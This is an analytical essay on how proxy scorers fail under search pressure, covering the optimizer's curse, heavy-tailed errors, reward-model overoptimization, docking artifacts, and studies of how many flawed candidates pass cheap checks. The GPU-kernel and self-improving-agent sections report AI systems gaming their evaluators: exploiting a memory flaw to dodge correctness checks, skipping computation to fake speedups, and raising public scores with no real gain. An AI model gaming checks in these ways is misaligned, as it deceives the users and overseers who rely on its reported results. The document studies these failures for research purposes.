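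Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment that combines each estimate with what the user already knows about the options. In the 10,000-candidate example with independent errors, the adjustment halves every score. The winner's adjusted score is then 2.72, a fair forecast of its true value. The ranking stays the same because every score was equally noisy.

When candidates have had different numbers of tests, the adjustment can also change their ranking. In the earlier Polyglot example, agent A solved 4 of 10 tasks and agent B solved 18 of 60. Suppose agents typically solve 20% of tasks, and the user gives that rate the weight of 20 extra tasks. A's adjusted rate is (4 + 4) / (10 + 20), or 26.7%. B's is (18 + 4) / (60 + 20), or 27.5%, which puts B slightly ahead.

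### Ten exploits among ten thousand candidates

This adjustment assumes well-behaved noise, and an exploitable flaw in the scorer breaks that assumption. Suppose that in ten of the same 10,000 candidates, an edit destroys the true value and adds 6 units to the proxy score. The proxy scores of these ten exploits average 6, with the same spread of 1.41 as the other candidates' scores.

To find out how many of them reach the top ten, look for the cutoff t that leaves ten candidates above it:

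9,990 × Pr(Z > t/1.41) + 10 × Pr(Z > (t − 6)/1.41) = 10

where Z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The solution is about t = 4.95, with 2.3 ordinary candidates and 7.7 exploits above it. Exploits thus take seven or eight of the top ten places, although they make up only one candidate in a thousand. More than 99 times out of 100, one of them also takes first place. The expected true value of the search's top pick drops from 2.72 to almost nothing.

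The result depends heavily on the size of the gain. If the edit had added 3 units instead of 6, exploits would have taken only one or two of the ten places.

The number of exploits among the top candidates also depends on how long the search runs. If the gain stays at 6 and the rate at one exploit per thousand candidates, a search of 1,000 has one expected exploit, which takes one of the top ten places. A search of 100,000 has about a hundred, and they fill all ten. The scorer is equally flawed in both searches, but a user who tests it on a short run may see little wrong with it.

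In the search of 10,000, a strict check of the top ten would usually be enough, because in about 97% of such runs they include the ordinary candidate with the highest proxy score. In the search of 100,000, the same check would almost always reject all ten.

These figures treat the candidates as independent draws, which is too optimistic for an evolutionary search. A child is measured again, so it doesn't inherit its parent's lucky measurement, but it does inherit an exploit in its parent's code. One early program with an exploit can therefore fill the top of an archive with its descendants, as happened in the worst run of the transaction task.

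### Errors with heavy tails

The gain of 6 units was arbitrary, and under normally distributed noise an error that large would occur about once in a billion measurements. Some errors instead follow a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Very large errors are still rare under such a distribution, but they are much more common than under normal noise, so a high score has to be interpreted differently.

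With normal noise, a high score usually combines a fairly high true value with a fairly high error. In the 10,000-candidate example, the chance that both reach 2.7 is about 1 in 83,000, while the chance that the error alone reaches 5.4 is 1 in 30 million. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x, it exceeds 10 by itself once in a thousand times. A true value above 3 combined with an error above 7 is about 250 times less likely. A very high score is then mostly due to error and provides almost no information about the candidate.

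*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general form of this contrast. The result concerns candidates whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the remaining candidates approaches the average true value of all candidates. If the errors are independent and light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

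The same model fits *best-of-N selection*, in which a language model writes N answers and a scorer picks one. A larger N amounts to a higher threshold. The scorer is often a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Beyond some point, further gains on the proxy go with losses on the true objective. Gao and colleagues gave this problem its usual name, overoptimization, in 2022. Kwa and colleagues note that their light-tailed theorem generalizes a consequence of an identity in that earlier work.

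They also looked at the tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed in most samples, but the larger model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. A 1,000-step search for high-scoring strings raised the larger model's reward to only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. These results are mildly encouraging for best-of-N, though both models are small by current standards, and the researchers expect that real errors are not independent of quality. The results are less relevant to scorers that compute a ratio or a running time. In the transaction task, a single exploit scored almost five times as much as the best complete program.

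Kwa and colleagues describe what happens in the limit, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, describe what happens as selection approaches it. When true value has a ceiling and errors follow a power law (a common heavy-tailed distribution), stricter selection on the proxy first raises the expected true value, then sharply lowers it to what it would be with no selection. In their plotted example, this happens even though the errors are so small that proxy and true value start out almost perfectly correlated.

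On the way down, the correlation among the top candidates turns negative, so that a higher score is evidence of a worse candidate. The reason is a peculiarity of power laws: among errors that exceed some level, the average overshoot is proportional to that level. If the density of the errors falls as 1/x to the power β, a candidate of true value g that clears a high threshold m has an average score of

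m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

With β = 3.5 and a threshold of 10, worthless candidates (g = 0) that pass score 16.7 on average, while perfect ones (g = 1) that pass average 16.0. A worthless candidate needs a larger error to pass, and the larger the error needed, the more the actual error exceeds it on average.

They calculate from this case that even if proxy and true value have a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% may already be counterproductive. By the same formula, a search that keeps one candidate in 10,000 would need a correlation of about 0.999999995 to avoid this. That is a worst case, but when true value also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the errors, selection in their example became harmful only at about one candidate in four million. When true value had the heavier tail, the correlation among the top candidates approached 1. A search for rare, very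 large improvements can therefore tolerate larger errors than a search near a ceiling, where the best candidates differ only slightly.

The outcome also depends on which candidates get the largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi built a case in which these errors tend to go to the candidates with the least true value, which is roughly how exploits behave. Stricter selection then drives the expected true value to its minimum, below what random choice would give. In their example, the collapse is faster when the errors have a lighter tail. Capping the score limits the damage, and Kwa and colleagues mention a bounded reward as one way to prevent the collapse. But a cap doesn't separate good candidates from bad ones. In the sorting example, the highest possible score was 1.0, and the routine that returned an empty list tied with the correct merge sort.

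### Fluorescent proteins

In the calculations with normal noise, the gap between the winner's score and its true value grows, but the true value still rises. In an experiment on green fluorescent protein, a jellyfish protein that biologists use as a glowing marker, the true value fell. Liu and colleagues used existing measurements of how brightly different versions of the protein glow. They trained a surrogate on versions close to the natural one, froze it, and used it to guide a search over a much wider range of sequences. As the selected sequences became less like the training examples, their predicted fluorescence rose to about 5.6, while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

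Neither noise nor a constant bias would produce this reversal. The surrogate had learned what small changes do to the natural protein, and it had to extrapolate for sequences with many changes. Where its extrapolation happened to be too high, the search found high scores and moved further in the same direction. Each round of selection therefore took the candidates to a region that the training data covered less well. A conventional accuracy test on other proteins close to the natural one would have missed the problem, because the search soon left that region. (Janus itself keeps correcting its surrogates with real results for this reason.)

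Liu and colleagues present the experiment as motivation for their system and do not report how many times they ran it, so it does not show how common such reversals are. The drop in measured fluorescence does show that a flawed proxy can lead a search to worse results, not just slow it down.

### Artifacts in molecular docking

Drug discovery tests the same idea on a larger scale, because chemists have tested many of the top-scoring molecules in the laboratory. *Docking* software fits a digital model of a small molecule into a pocket of a protein and scores the fit. A docking screen scores a whole library of molecules this way, and chemists then make and test a few of the best. The library is fixed before the screen starts, so the molecules can't be adapted to the score. Any concentration of scoring errors among the top molecules therefore comes from selection alone, as in the 10,000-candidate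 calculation.

Docking scores are known to be consistently biased towards large molecules. *Molecular Dynamics-Guided Triage of Approved Drugs Against Escherichia coli Resistance Targets*, a 2026 study, screened approved drugs against several bacterial proteins. Scores improved with the number of atoms at every target, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.78 (lower docking scores are better), and the same few large drugs topped the lists for unrelated proteins. Two antibiotics known to work, trimethoprim and novobiocin, ranked in the middle, so the bias causes false rejections as well as false acceptances.

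Larger molecules reach good docking scores more easily, and a program that designs new molecules can exploit this bias much more than one that selects from a fixed list. In *Directly optimizing for synthesizability in generative molecular design using retrosynthesis models*, a search that optimized only the docking score produced heavier and less drug-like molecules than searches that also rewarded drug-likeness. The search was limited to 1,000 scoring calls, and the paper describes it as only beginning to exploit the scorer.

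Brian Shoichet's group at the University of California, San Francisco, has studied how the top of the ranking changes as the library grows. The group was screening more than 100 million molecules in 2019, and libraries of several billion were becoming routine five years later, according to the drug-discovery blog Practical Fragments (2024). In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) found that the best docking scores improved in proportion to the logarithm of the library's size, so each tenfold expansion brought the same gain. But they also report in their preprint that, in simulations and in real screens, artifacts can increasingly crowd the very highest ranks as libraries grow. These molecules score well because of flaws in the scoring function and turn out to be inactive in the laboratory. The flaws differ from one target protein to another,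 which makes a general repair difficult.

The logarithmic growth in scores is typical of an exponential tail, which lies between a normal tail and a power-law tail. The highest of n normal draws grows more slowly than the logarithm of n, and the highest of n power-law draws grows much faster. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis, when errors are exponential and true value has a ceiling, higher scores beyond some point bring neither gain nor loss in true value. This is only a rough fit, because docking errors need not have the same tail as docking scores.

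One remedy is to score the top molecules again with a method that has different flaws. In *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), Shoichet and his collaborators used two more demanding physical calculations. One models the surrounding water in a simplified way, and the other estimates the binding energy directly. In retrospective tests on nine targets, the second score lowered the rank of high-scoring molecules that don't bind. *On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens* (2025) tested simple formulas, machine learning, molecular mechanics and quantum mechanics, with less success. The more sophisticated methods usually did best, but none reliably separated known binders from inactive molecules across all the assays.

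A larger library can still be worth having. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* reports a screen of 1.7 billion molecules against β-lactamase, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to penicillin-like antibiotics. The researchers tested 1,521 of the molecules and compared the results with an earlier screen of 99 million, from which chemists had tested 44. The hit rate, the share of tested molecules that worked, was twice as high in the larger screen. In that screen, hit rates and potency improved steadily with docking score, without the downturn that heavy-tailed errors would cause. Artifacts evidently did not dominate the ranking for this enzyme, though they may for other targets.

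The comparison is itself limited, because 44 tests are very few. If the true hit rate were 20%, an estimate from 44 tests would have a standard error of 6 percentage points. When the researchers drew smaller samples from their 1,521 results, the hit rate became stable only with several hundred molecules. A user who strictly checks ten or twenty finalists will learn whether those candidates are good, but little about how often the cheap scorer is wrong.

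## How much exploitation passes the cheap stage: the measurements

Several research groups have applied a stricter check to candidates that had already passed a quick one. The stricter check rejected between under 10% and more than 90% of them, depending on the study and what it counted as a failure. Only some of these rejections were for exploits, and the rest were for ordinary errors, poor workmanship and correct answers to the wrong question. About half of the studies involved no search loop.

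### Bug fixes that pass the tests

The oldest figures come from automatic program repair and predate large language models. A repair system starts from a program that fails at least one test, tries many small edits, and accepts an edited version if it passes the whole test suite. GenProg, a prominent early system, used evolutionary search and scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed. Published results listed 55 of 105 defects in real software as fixed.

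In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems. They checked first whether each patch gave the right outputs on the tests used to accept it, and then whether it fixed the defect.

| System | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a patch that gives right outputs on the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
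|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Most of GenProg's false repairs passed because some test scripts checked only whether the program exited without an error code, not whether its output was correct. With those scripts, 53 of the 55 repairs that passed were wrong (96%). Corrected scripts would have rejected 37 of the wrong repairs, but 16 of the remaining 18 were also wrong, so the share of wrong repairs would have fallen only to 89%.

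Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests, 104 amounted to deleting a piece of the program. If a feature crashes in one test and no other test needs it, removing the feature gives a perfect score. Some of these deletions removed important checks or opened new security holes. To find out how much the elaborate search had contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It found test-passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the other three systems.

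They also reran GenProg with fixed scripts and extra tests that exposed each wrong patch, and it produced no patches, possibly because there were almost no correct patches to find. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined the patches that two newer systems could generate. Each defect typically had at most one correct patch. Wrong patches that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more common, so the first patch to pass in such a space will nearly always be wrong.

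Language models write much better patches, but the people who maintain the code would still reject many that pass the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) covers 296 patches that five models wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of the SWE-bench bug reports. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, hired four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review the patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

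The maintainers rejected between half and two thirds of the models' patches that passed the tests. But maintainers disagree with one another and with their own past decisions. When METR showed them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. Dividing the models' acceptance rate by that baseline adjusts for this inconsistency, and by the adjusted figure about half of the test-passing patches still failed review.

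Few of these failures look like exploits. Maintainers gave three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the reported problem. Only the last two mean that the patch doesn't work, so a stricter set of tests would have caught some of the rejected patches and left the badly written ones alone. Each model also had a single attempt and no reviewer's comments to respond to, which human developers normally get. The newest models in the study date from the second half of 2025, and METR warns that later ones may do differently. (An earlier METR study had used one model, 18 tasks and METR's own reviewers. Its changes averaged over 500 lines against about 17 in the later sample, so the two results don't combine.)

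METR also measured false rejections, which is rare. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bug reports, and found only one report where the tests had rejected a valid fix. That is 3.7%, though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 19%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that tests taken from real projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change.

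### Proofs that answer the wrong question

When no test suite exists, a language model can act as the cheap check. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in an online database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe what followed. The agent's built-in verifier, which reads proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, marked 212 of the responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded them. They set aside 12 as ambiguous and divided the other 200 as follows:

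| Verdict | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but not an answer to the problem Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The slip-through rate is 68.5% if the user wants a valid proof of the statement as written, and 93.5% if the user wants the intended problem solved. If the user wants a new result, it rises to 97.5%, because 8 of the 13 correct answers were already in the literature.

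The middle group consists mostly of trivial solutions. Most arose because a technical term had two accepted meanings and nobody had told the agent which one the database used. In other cases the problem statement was missing a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers. A statement with a missing condition is often far easier than the intended problem, so an agent is more likely to solve it. Flawed statements are therefore more common among the accepted answers than among the problems.

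Requiring computer-checked proofs would have eliminated the 137 flawed arguments but not these 50. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, explains that a proof checker verifies a proof of the proposition it receives, whether or not that proposition expresses the intended problem. The paper's audit of a public collection of formally stated conjectures found some that did not. The formal version of one Erdős problem, about the smallest triangle among a set of points, allowed negative areas and coinciding vertices.

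The strict stage in the Erdős study was also a cascade. Mathematicians who mostly worked in other fields quickly narrowed the candidates to 27, which specialists then examined. The slowest step was establishing what each problem meant and whether anyone had already solved it. That step substantially reduced the count of meaningful solutions, which fell again when outside experts saw the drafts. If the team had stopped earlier, it would have reported a lower slip-through rate.

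Nobody graded the 488 responses that the verifier did not pass, so the study does not estimate false rejections, and 13 out of 700 is not the agent's success rate.

### GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Faster kernels make machine learning cheaper, and running time is easy to measure, so kernel writing has become a popular task for language-model search. The usual quick check runs the kernel on a few random inputs of one size and tests whether its outputs match those of a reference, within a tolerance. The reference normally comes from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The check then times both the kernel and the reference.

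In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that it said produced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user looked through some of the kernels and found that the system had used a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana acknowledged that this happened "in a number of cases", which is too vague to give a rate.

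Sakana's researchers published a stricter benchmark that September in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They first ran a new evolutionary system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the most widely used benchmark of this kind. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it dropped to 1.49x when they excluded every task with a known flaw.

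Lange and colleagues list nearly 90 of the 200 tasks as flawed. In some, the correct outputs are so close to zero or vary so little that a kernel can skip most of the work and still pass. In most, the reference does needless work, so even a correct kernel can show a meaningless speedup. In one example, a kernel correctly multiplies by a diagonal matrix 51 times faster than the reference, but the reference uses a slow method that no careful programmer would choose. The drop from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore reflects both exploits and inefficient references, and it can't be converted into a slip-through rate because Lange and colleagues filtered tasks, not kernels.

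Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, separated the two effects for newer models. They did not run a search. Each of seven models wrote five independent kernels per problem, and the fastest correct one counted. The researchers then made two changes to the scoring:

- They let the PyTorch reference use a faster number format that recent graphics processors support.
- They added hidden tests in which the input numbers were three times as large, a hundred times smaller, or reversed in sign.

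Together these changes lowered the best model, GPT-5.5, from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed. The fairer reference caused most of the drop. On chains of several operations, it cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it by only another 3%. The hidden tests mattered more on single operations, where they lowered the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. Overall, the hidden tests affected 11.6% of problems.

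Some of the kernels that failed the hidden tests were plain exploits. One scored a 374-fold speedup by doing no computation on inputs of the expected size, which gave the right answer on the standard tests because every number in them was positive. GPT-5.5 still had a correct kernel for 99% of the single-operation problems after the hidden tests, because when one of five independent samples failed, four others remained. An evolutionary archive offers less protection because children inherit their parents' exploits.

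The largest audit so far, *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026), covers 2,638 kernels that a public system had already accepted. The kernels come from a collection of transcripts made for training language models. The collection does not label kernels as correct, so the audit counted a kernel as accepted if it had a recorded speedup. Among other things, the verifier checked whether a kernel still worked on inputs of other sizes, gave the same answer every time, and kept enough precision in long sums.

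One check proved decisive. Computers mark undefined results as "not a number" and overflowing ones as infinite. If such a value enters a calculation, PyTorch usually passes it on, and many kernels instead returned an ordinary number. In training, this can turn a visible fault into silently corrupted data. A user whose data never contain such values may not care. The check alone failed 868 kernels, and the results depend heavily on whether it counts:

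| | All checks | Without the check on undefined and infinite values |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels with any violation | 62.1% | 42.9% |
| Kernels with a failure that no choice of tolerance could excuse | 39.5% | 8.7% |

The first column is the relevant one for someone who wants a drop-in replacement for a PyTorch function. The second is closer to what matters for someone who wants right answers on ordinary data, though even its upper figure includes some failures that would pass under a looser tolerance. Most of the failures that Shah and Shrestha describe are ordinary errors. When they tested their verifier, it rejected 19 deliberately broken kernels and passed one that they had separately shown to be correct.

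Stricter output checks cannot reveal everything a user might object to. In *KernelBench v0.1*, the benchmark's maintainers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab list programs that produce correct outputs on any input but call an existing library when the task was to write a new kernel. *KernelAudit* (2026), a study of kernel checkers, also finds that output tests alone leave such violations unresolved. The output-based rates therefore understate exploitation for a user who needs new code.

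### Exploits with and without a search loop

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) is the only one of the kernel studies that follows exploitation through an optimization run. It gave agents built on three frontier models a set of public tasks for feedback, let them improve their programs over many steps, and scored the programs on tasks hidden from the agents. In 73.8% of the runs on KernelBench, the public score rose with no gain on the hidden tasks. The same happened in 46.8% of the runs on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems.

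The share also grew with the length of the run, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This is the most direct measurement of the effect that the earlier calculations predict. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* counts every public gain without a hidden gain as reward hacking, the usual name for exploiting a score, so it includes programs that only overfit the public tasks or got lucky on them. The 73.8% is therefore an upper limit on the share due to cheating.

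But exploits can also occur without a search loop. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports two kernels that skipped the required work and passed because KernelBench's tolerance was too loose for those tasks. Both came from plain sampling, with "no optimisation pressure". Two kernels are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they mean that a user can't assume a short run is free of exploits.

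More selection can also coincide with less cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a search repeatedly rewrote the software around a research agent and kept versions that did well on a set of graded tasks, which did not include kernel writing. When the researchers tested successive versions on 38 kernel-writing cases, the later ones exploited the scoring less often. The researchers could not identify which rewrites were responsible. This result is compatible with the one in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* because this search never optimized the kernel score.

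### Validation scores and test scores

The problem is milder for machine-learning research agents. These agents write programs that train models on a dataset, then compare the models on a *validation set*, examples held back from training. The agent submits the model with the best validation score, which is then scored on a separate test set. Both sets usually come from the same source, so the check used during search is a noisier version of the strict one.

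*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy, tree-based and evolutionary search on past competitions from Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete on prediction tasks. The best combination won a medal in 47.7% of attempts. The paper also examined what would have happened if the agent had picked its final submission by test score, which no real contestant could do. The medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team.

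That gap is not a slip-through rate. It also overstates the harm from selecting by validation score, because selecting by test score is subject to the optimizer's curse too.

The follow-up looked for the cause. In the original arrangement, each agent chose its own validation examples and reported its own score. Under those conditions Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw the same decline as earlier work, with test results peaking early and then getting worse. They then fixed the split once for all candidates, hid the answers from the agents and had a separate program compute the scores. The comparison, in average leaderboard percentile, came out like this:

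| Scoring | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden, external scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With the new scoring, picking models by test score would have gained only about 4 more percentile points. Making the final choice on fresh examples, rather than the ones that had guided the search, also made little difference. If the agents had been memorizing the search examples, choosing on fresh ones should have produced noticeably better models. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, including lucky splits and bugs that produced perfect scores.

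This is good evidence against memorization at the scale of these runs. It is weaker evidence about what caused the decline, because the new scoring changed three things at once and would have made lucky splits, buggy scoring code and agents gaming their own reports all less common.

It is less clear whether the gap stays small elsewhere. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tries to explain why it stays small in natural machine-learning research, but *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) finds that the model with the best validation score often doesn't have the best test score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-6-Astra had the best validation score but scored 13.5% on the test set, below Kimi-K3's 22.4%. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so a drop in score between them proves little, but a harder test alone would not normally change which model scores higher.

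### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

Because a slip-through rate also depends on how many candidates were good to begin with, it would be a mistake to rank these cheap checks by theirs. Shah and Shrestha cite an experiment in which the standard kernel test caught 1,805 of 2,467 deliberately broken kernels and rejected none of 1,882 correct ones. A bad kernel therefore had a 27% chance of passing and a good one always passed. Applied to two batches of 1,000 kernels, the test gives:

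| | Batch with 500 good kernels | Batch with 50 good kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Good kernels that pass | 500 | 50 |
| Bad kernels that pass | 134 | 255 |
| Slip-through rate | 21% | 84% |

A tolerance fitted to each operation did better in the same experiment. It caught 82% of the broken kernels, at the price of rejecting about 1% of the correct ones. In the second batch this brings the slip-through rate down only to 77%. Having more good kernels to begin with helps far more than the better test does. (Deliberately broken kernels may be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes that models make, so the percentages are only illustrative.)

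The base rate of correct solutions probably explains much of the difference between GenProg's 96% and METR's half. Correct patches were extremely rare among the edits GenProg could make, while the models in METR's study often solved the problem outright. The Erdős problems are closer to GenProg's case, since few of the agent's proofs were correct.

The standard used in the strict check matters as much. For the same candidates, changing the standard moves the Erdős figure from 68.5% to 97.5% and the kernel audit's from 8.7% to 62.1%. The maintainers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so any raw rejection rate from that study partly reflects the reviewers.

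Search pressure is the third influence, but there is little evidence on it. We can learn little about its effect by comparing a search study with a sampling study, because the tasks, models and checks also differ. The rise from 26.4% to 57.8% avoids that problem because it was measured within one study, but it is only one result.

In the table, "search loop" means that earlier scores influenced later candidates. The other studies measured single attempts, independent samples or an existing collection.

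| Study | Cheap check | Strict check | Examined | Rejected | Kind of failure | How candidates arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, GenProg | Test suite, some scripts faulty | Analysis of each patch and new tests | 55 defects reported fixed | 96%; 89% of the 18 that sound scripts would pass | Mostly deleted functionality | Search loop |
| METR | Benchmark tests | Project maintainers | 265 patches | About half, adjusted for the human baseline | Ordinary errors and poor code quality | One attempt per bug report |
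| Feng and colleagues | AI verifier | Mathematicians | 200 proofs | 68.5% flawed; 93.5% with misread problems | Ordinary errors and trivial solutions | One response per problem |
| Shah and Shrestha | Recorded speedup from the source system | Battery of contract checks | 2,638 kernels | 8.7% to 62.1%, depending on the standard | Mostly ordinary errors | Existing collection |
| Zhang and colleagues, kernels | Standard random inputs | Four input ranges | 250 problems, seven models | 11.6% of problems affected | Exploits and ordinary errors | Best of five samples |
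| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Public tasks | Hidden tasks | Thousands of agent runs | 73.8% on kernels; 46.8% on algorithms | Exploits and overfitting, not separated | Search loop |
| Lange and colleagues | KernelBench | Removal of flawed tasks | 200 tasks | No rate; speedup falls from 3.13 to 1.49 | Exploits and slow references | Search loop |
| Toledo and colleagues | Validation score | Test score | Past Kaggle competitions | No rate; 9 to 13 points of medal rate lost | Probably noise and scoring bugs | Search loop |

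## What the search loses when its scorer is too strict

Because so many bad candidates pass cheap checks, a user may want the search-time scorer to accept only completely correct ones. This can work for an easy task, but for a hard one it removes *partial credit*, the graded score for a candidate that meets some requirements but not all. A near miss then scores no better than a program that does nothing. Partial credit has a drawback too, because the search can exploit it.

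### Five faults

Take a program with five faults, and a language model whose every proposal repairs each remaining fault with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

Under a pass-or-fail scorer, a program with only one to four of the five repairs it needs scores zero, and the search discards it. The next proposal starts again from the original program, so a single proposal must make all five repairs. The chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so the search needs 100,000 proposals on average.

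Now let the scorer count repaired faults and let the search keep every improvement. The chance that a given fault is gone after n proposals is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and the chance that all five are gone is that number to the fifth power. The expected number of proposals is therefore the sum, over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of

1 − (1 − 0.9ⁿ)⁵

which comes to about 22. (If each proposal could work on only one fault, the answer would be 50.)

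The advantage shrinks quickly as the model gets better at the task:

| Chance of repairing each fault | Expected proposals, pass-or-fail | Expected proposals, each repair kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 412 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

Strict scoring may lose very little when the model is strong and the task is only moderately hard. So if an experiment finds no benefit from partial credit, the reason may just be that the model could often solve the tasks in one attempt.

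The calculation assumes that proposals never break working parts, but this assumption doesn't matter much. If each proposal breaks each working part with probability 0.1, and the search keeps a child only when it has more working parts than its parent, the expected number of proposals rises from 22 to about 30. Even if half of the working parts break each time, it is about 200.

A second assumption is that every repair raises the score, which tests don't guarantee. If every available test needs all five parts to work, a program fails all of them until the last part is repaired, so the share of tests passed gives no more information than a pass-or-fail score.

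The assumption most likely to fail is that every partial success leads towards a full one. A sorting routine that tries every order of the input until it finds a sorted one might pass four tests on short lists and score 0.8. The fifth test uses a list of a thousand numbers, and no small edit will make this routine fast enough to pass it. A half-finished merge sort that passes two tests scores 0.4, so a search that keeps only its highest-scoring program discards the merge sort.

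If a run can escape such a dead end only by getting everything right in one proposal, escaping again takes 100,000 proposals. When just one run in a hundred gets stuck this way, the average rises from 22 proposals to about 1,000. Restarting after 100 proposals without progress would bring it back to about 23. An archive of different kinds of program has a similar effect, since it can keep the merge sort in a separate cell.

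### Yes-or-no questions with graded scores

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 that all touch one another. A scorer could count how many of the 21 pairs touch, but two cylinders touch only when their axes are exactly 2 apart, and an edit almost never produces an exact distance by chance. They instead had AlphaEvolve minimize the sum of (2 − d)² over all pairs, where d is the distance between two axes. This loss falls whenever a pair gets closer to touching.

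Within two hours the loss was around 10⁻²³, so a typical pair of cylinders missed contact by less than a trillionth of the radius. An earlier calculation had taken about four months of processor time for one arrangement and a month for another, but it produced a proof, which AlphaEvolve's arrangement would still need. Georgiev and colleagues report that the continuous loss made the search faster and more successful than counting contacts would have, but they give no figures for counting. The continuous loss also needed a bounded cube to prevent near-parallel cylinders from being scored as touching.

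With eight cylinders, the loss never fell below 0.003, or roughly a hundredth of the radius per pair. This is weak evidence that no such arrangement exists, and a count of contacts could hardly have provided it.

A near miss may also be the best result that exists. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for 17 points in the plane, no six of which form a convex hexagon, with the number of hexagons as the loss. AlphaEvolve got it down to one. Mathematicians had already proved that 17 points always contain at least one, so the loss could not reach zero. From the graded score alone, a researcher could not have told this case from one in which a single edit would succeed.

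### Right value, wrong register

The most direct comparison of a strict and a lenient score predates the era of language models. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) described STOKE, a program that searches for faster versions of short pieces of machine code by making random edits. It always accepts an edit that improves the score and sometimes accepts one that worsens it, with a probability that shrinks the more the score worsens.

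STOKE uses a theorem prover to check exactly whether two pieces of code always do the same thing. The prover could do well under 100 checks a second, while an emulator could run almost 500,000 test cases a second. Scoring candidates by the prover's yes-or-no answer would also have given every wrong program the same score, so the search would have moved among them at random. STOKE therefore runs each candidate on test inputs, counts how many bits of its output are wrong, and calls the prover only when that count reaches zero.

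Even this graded cost was too strict, because it checked each result only against the correct register, one of the processor's small storage slots. In an example with four-bit registers, the right answer is in the wrong register, and all four bits in the correct register are wrong. The original cost is 4, the worst possible. The improved version compares the answer with every register of the same size and adds a small penalty for a wrong location, which lowers the cost to 1.

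Schkufza and colleagues compared the lenient and strict scorers on a cryptography routine that multiplies large numbers. The search with the strict scorer did only slightly better than random search in the time the lenient one took to reach a perfect score. They explain that when a correct value earns credit wherever it appears, the search can try several calculations side by side in one candidate. The comparison covers a single routine, but the two scorers differed only in how they gave credit.

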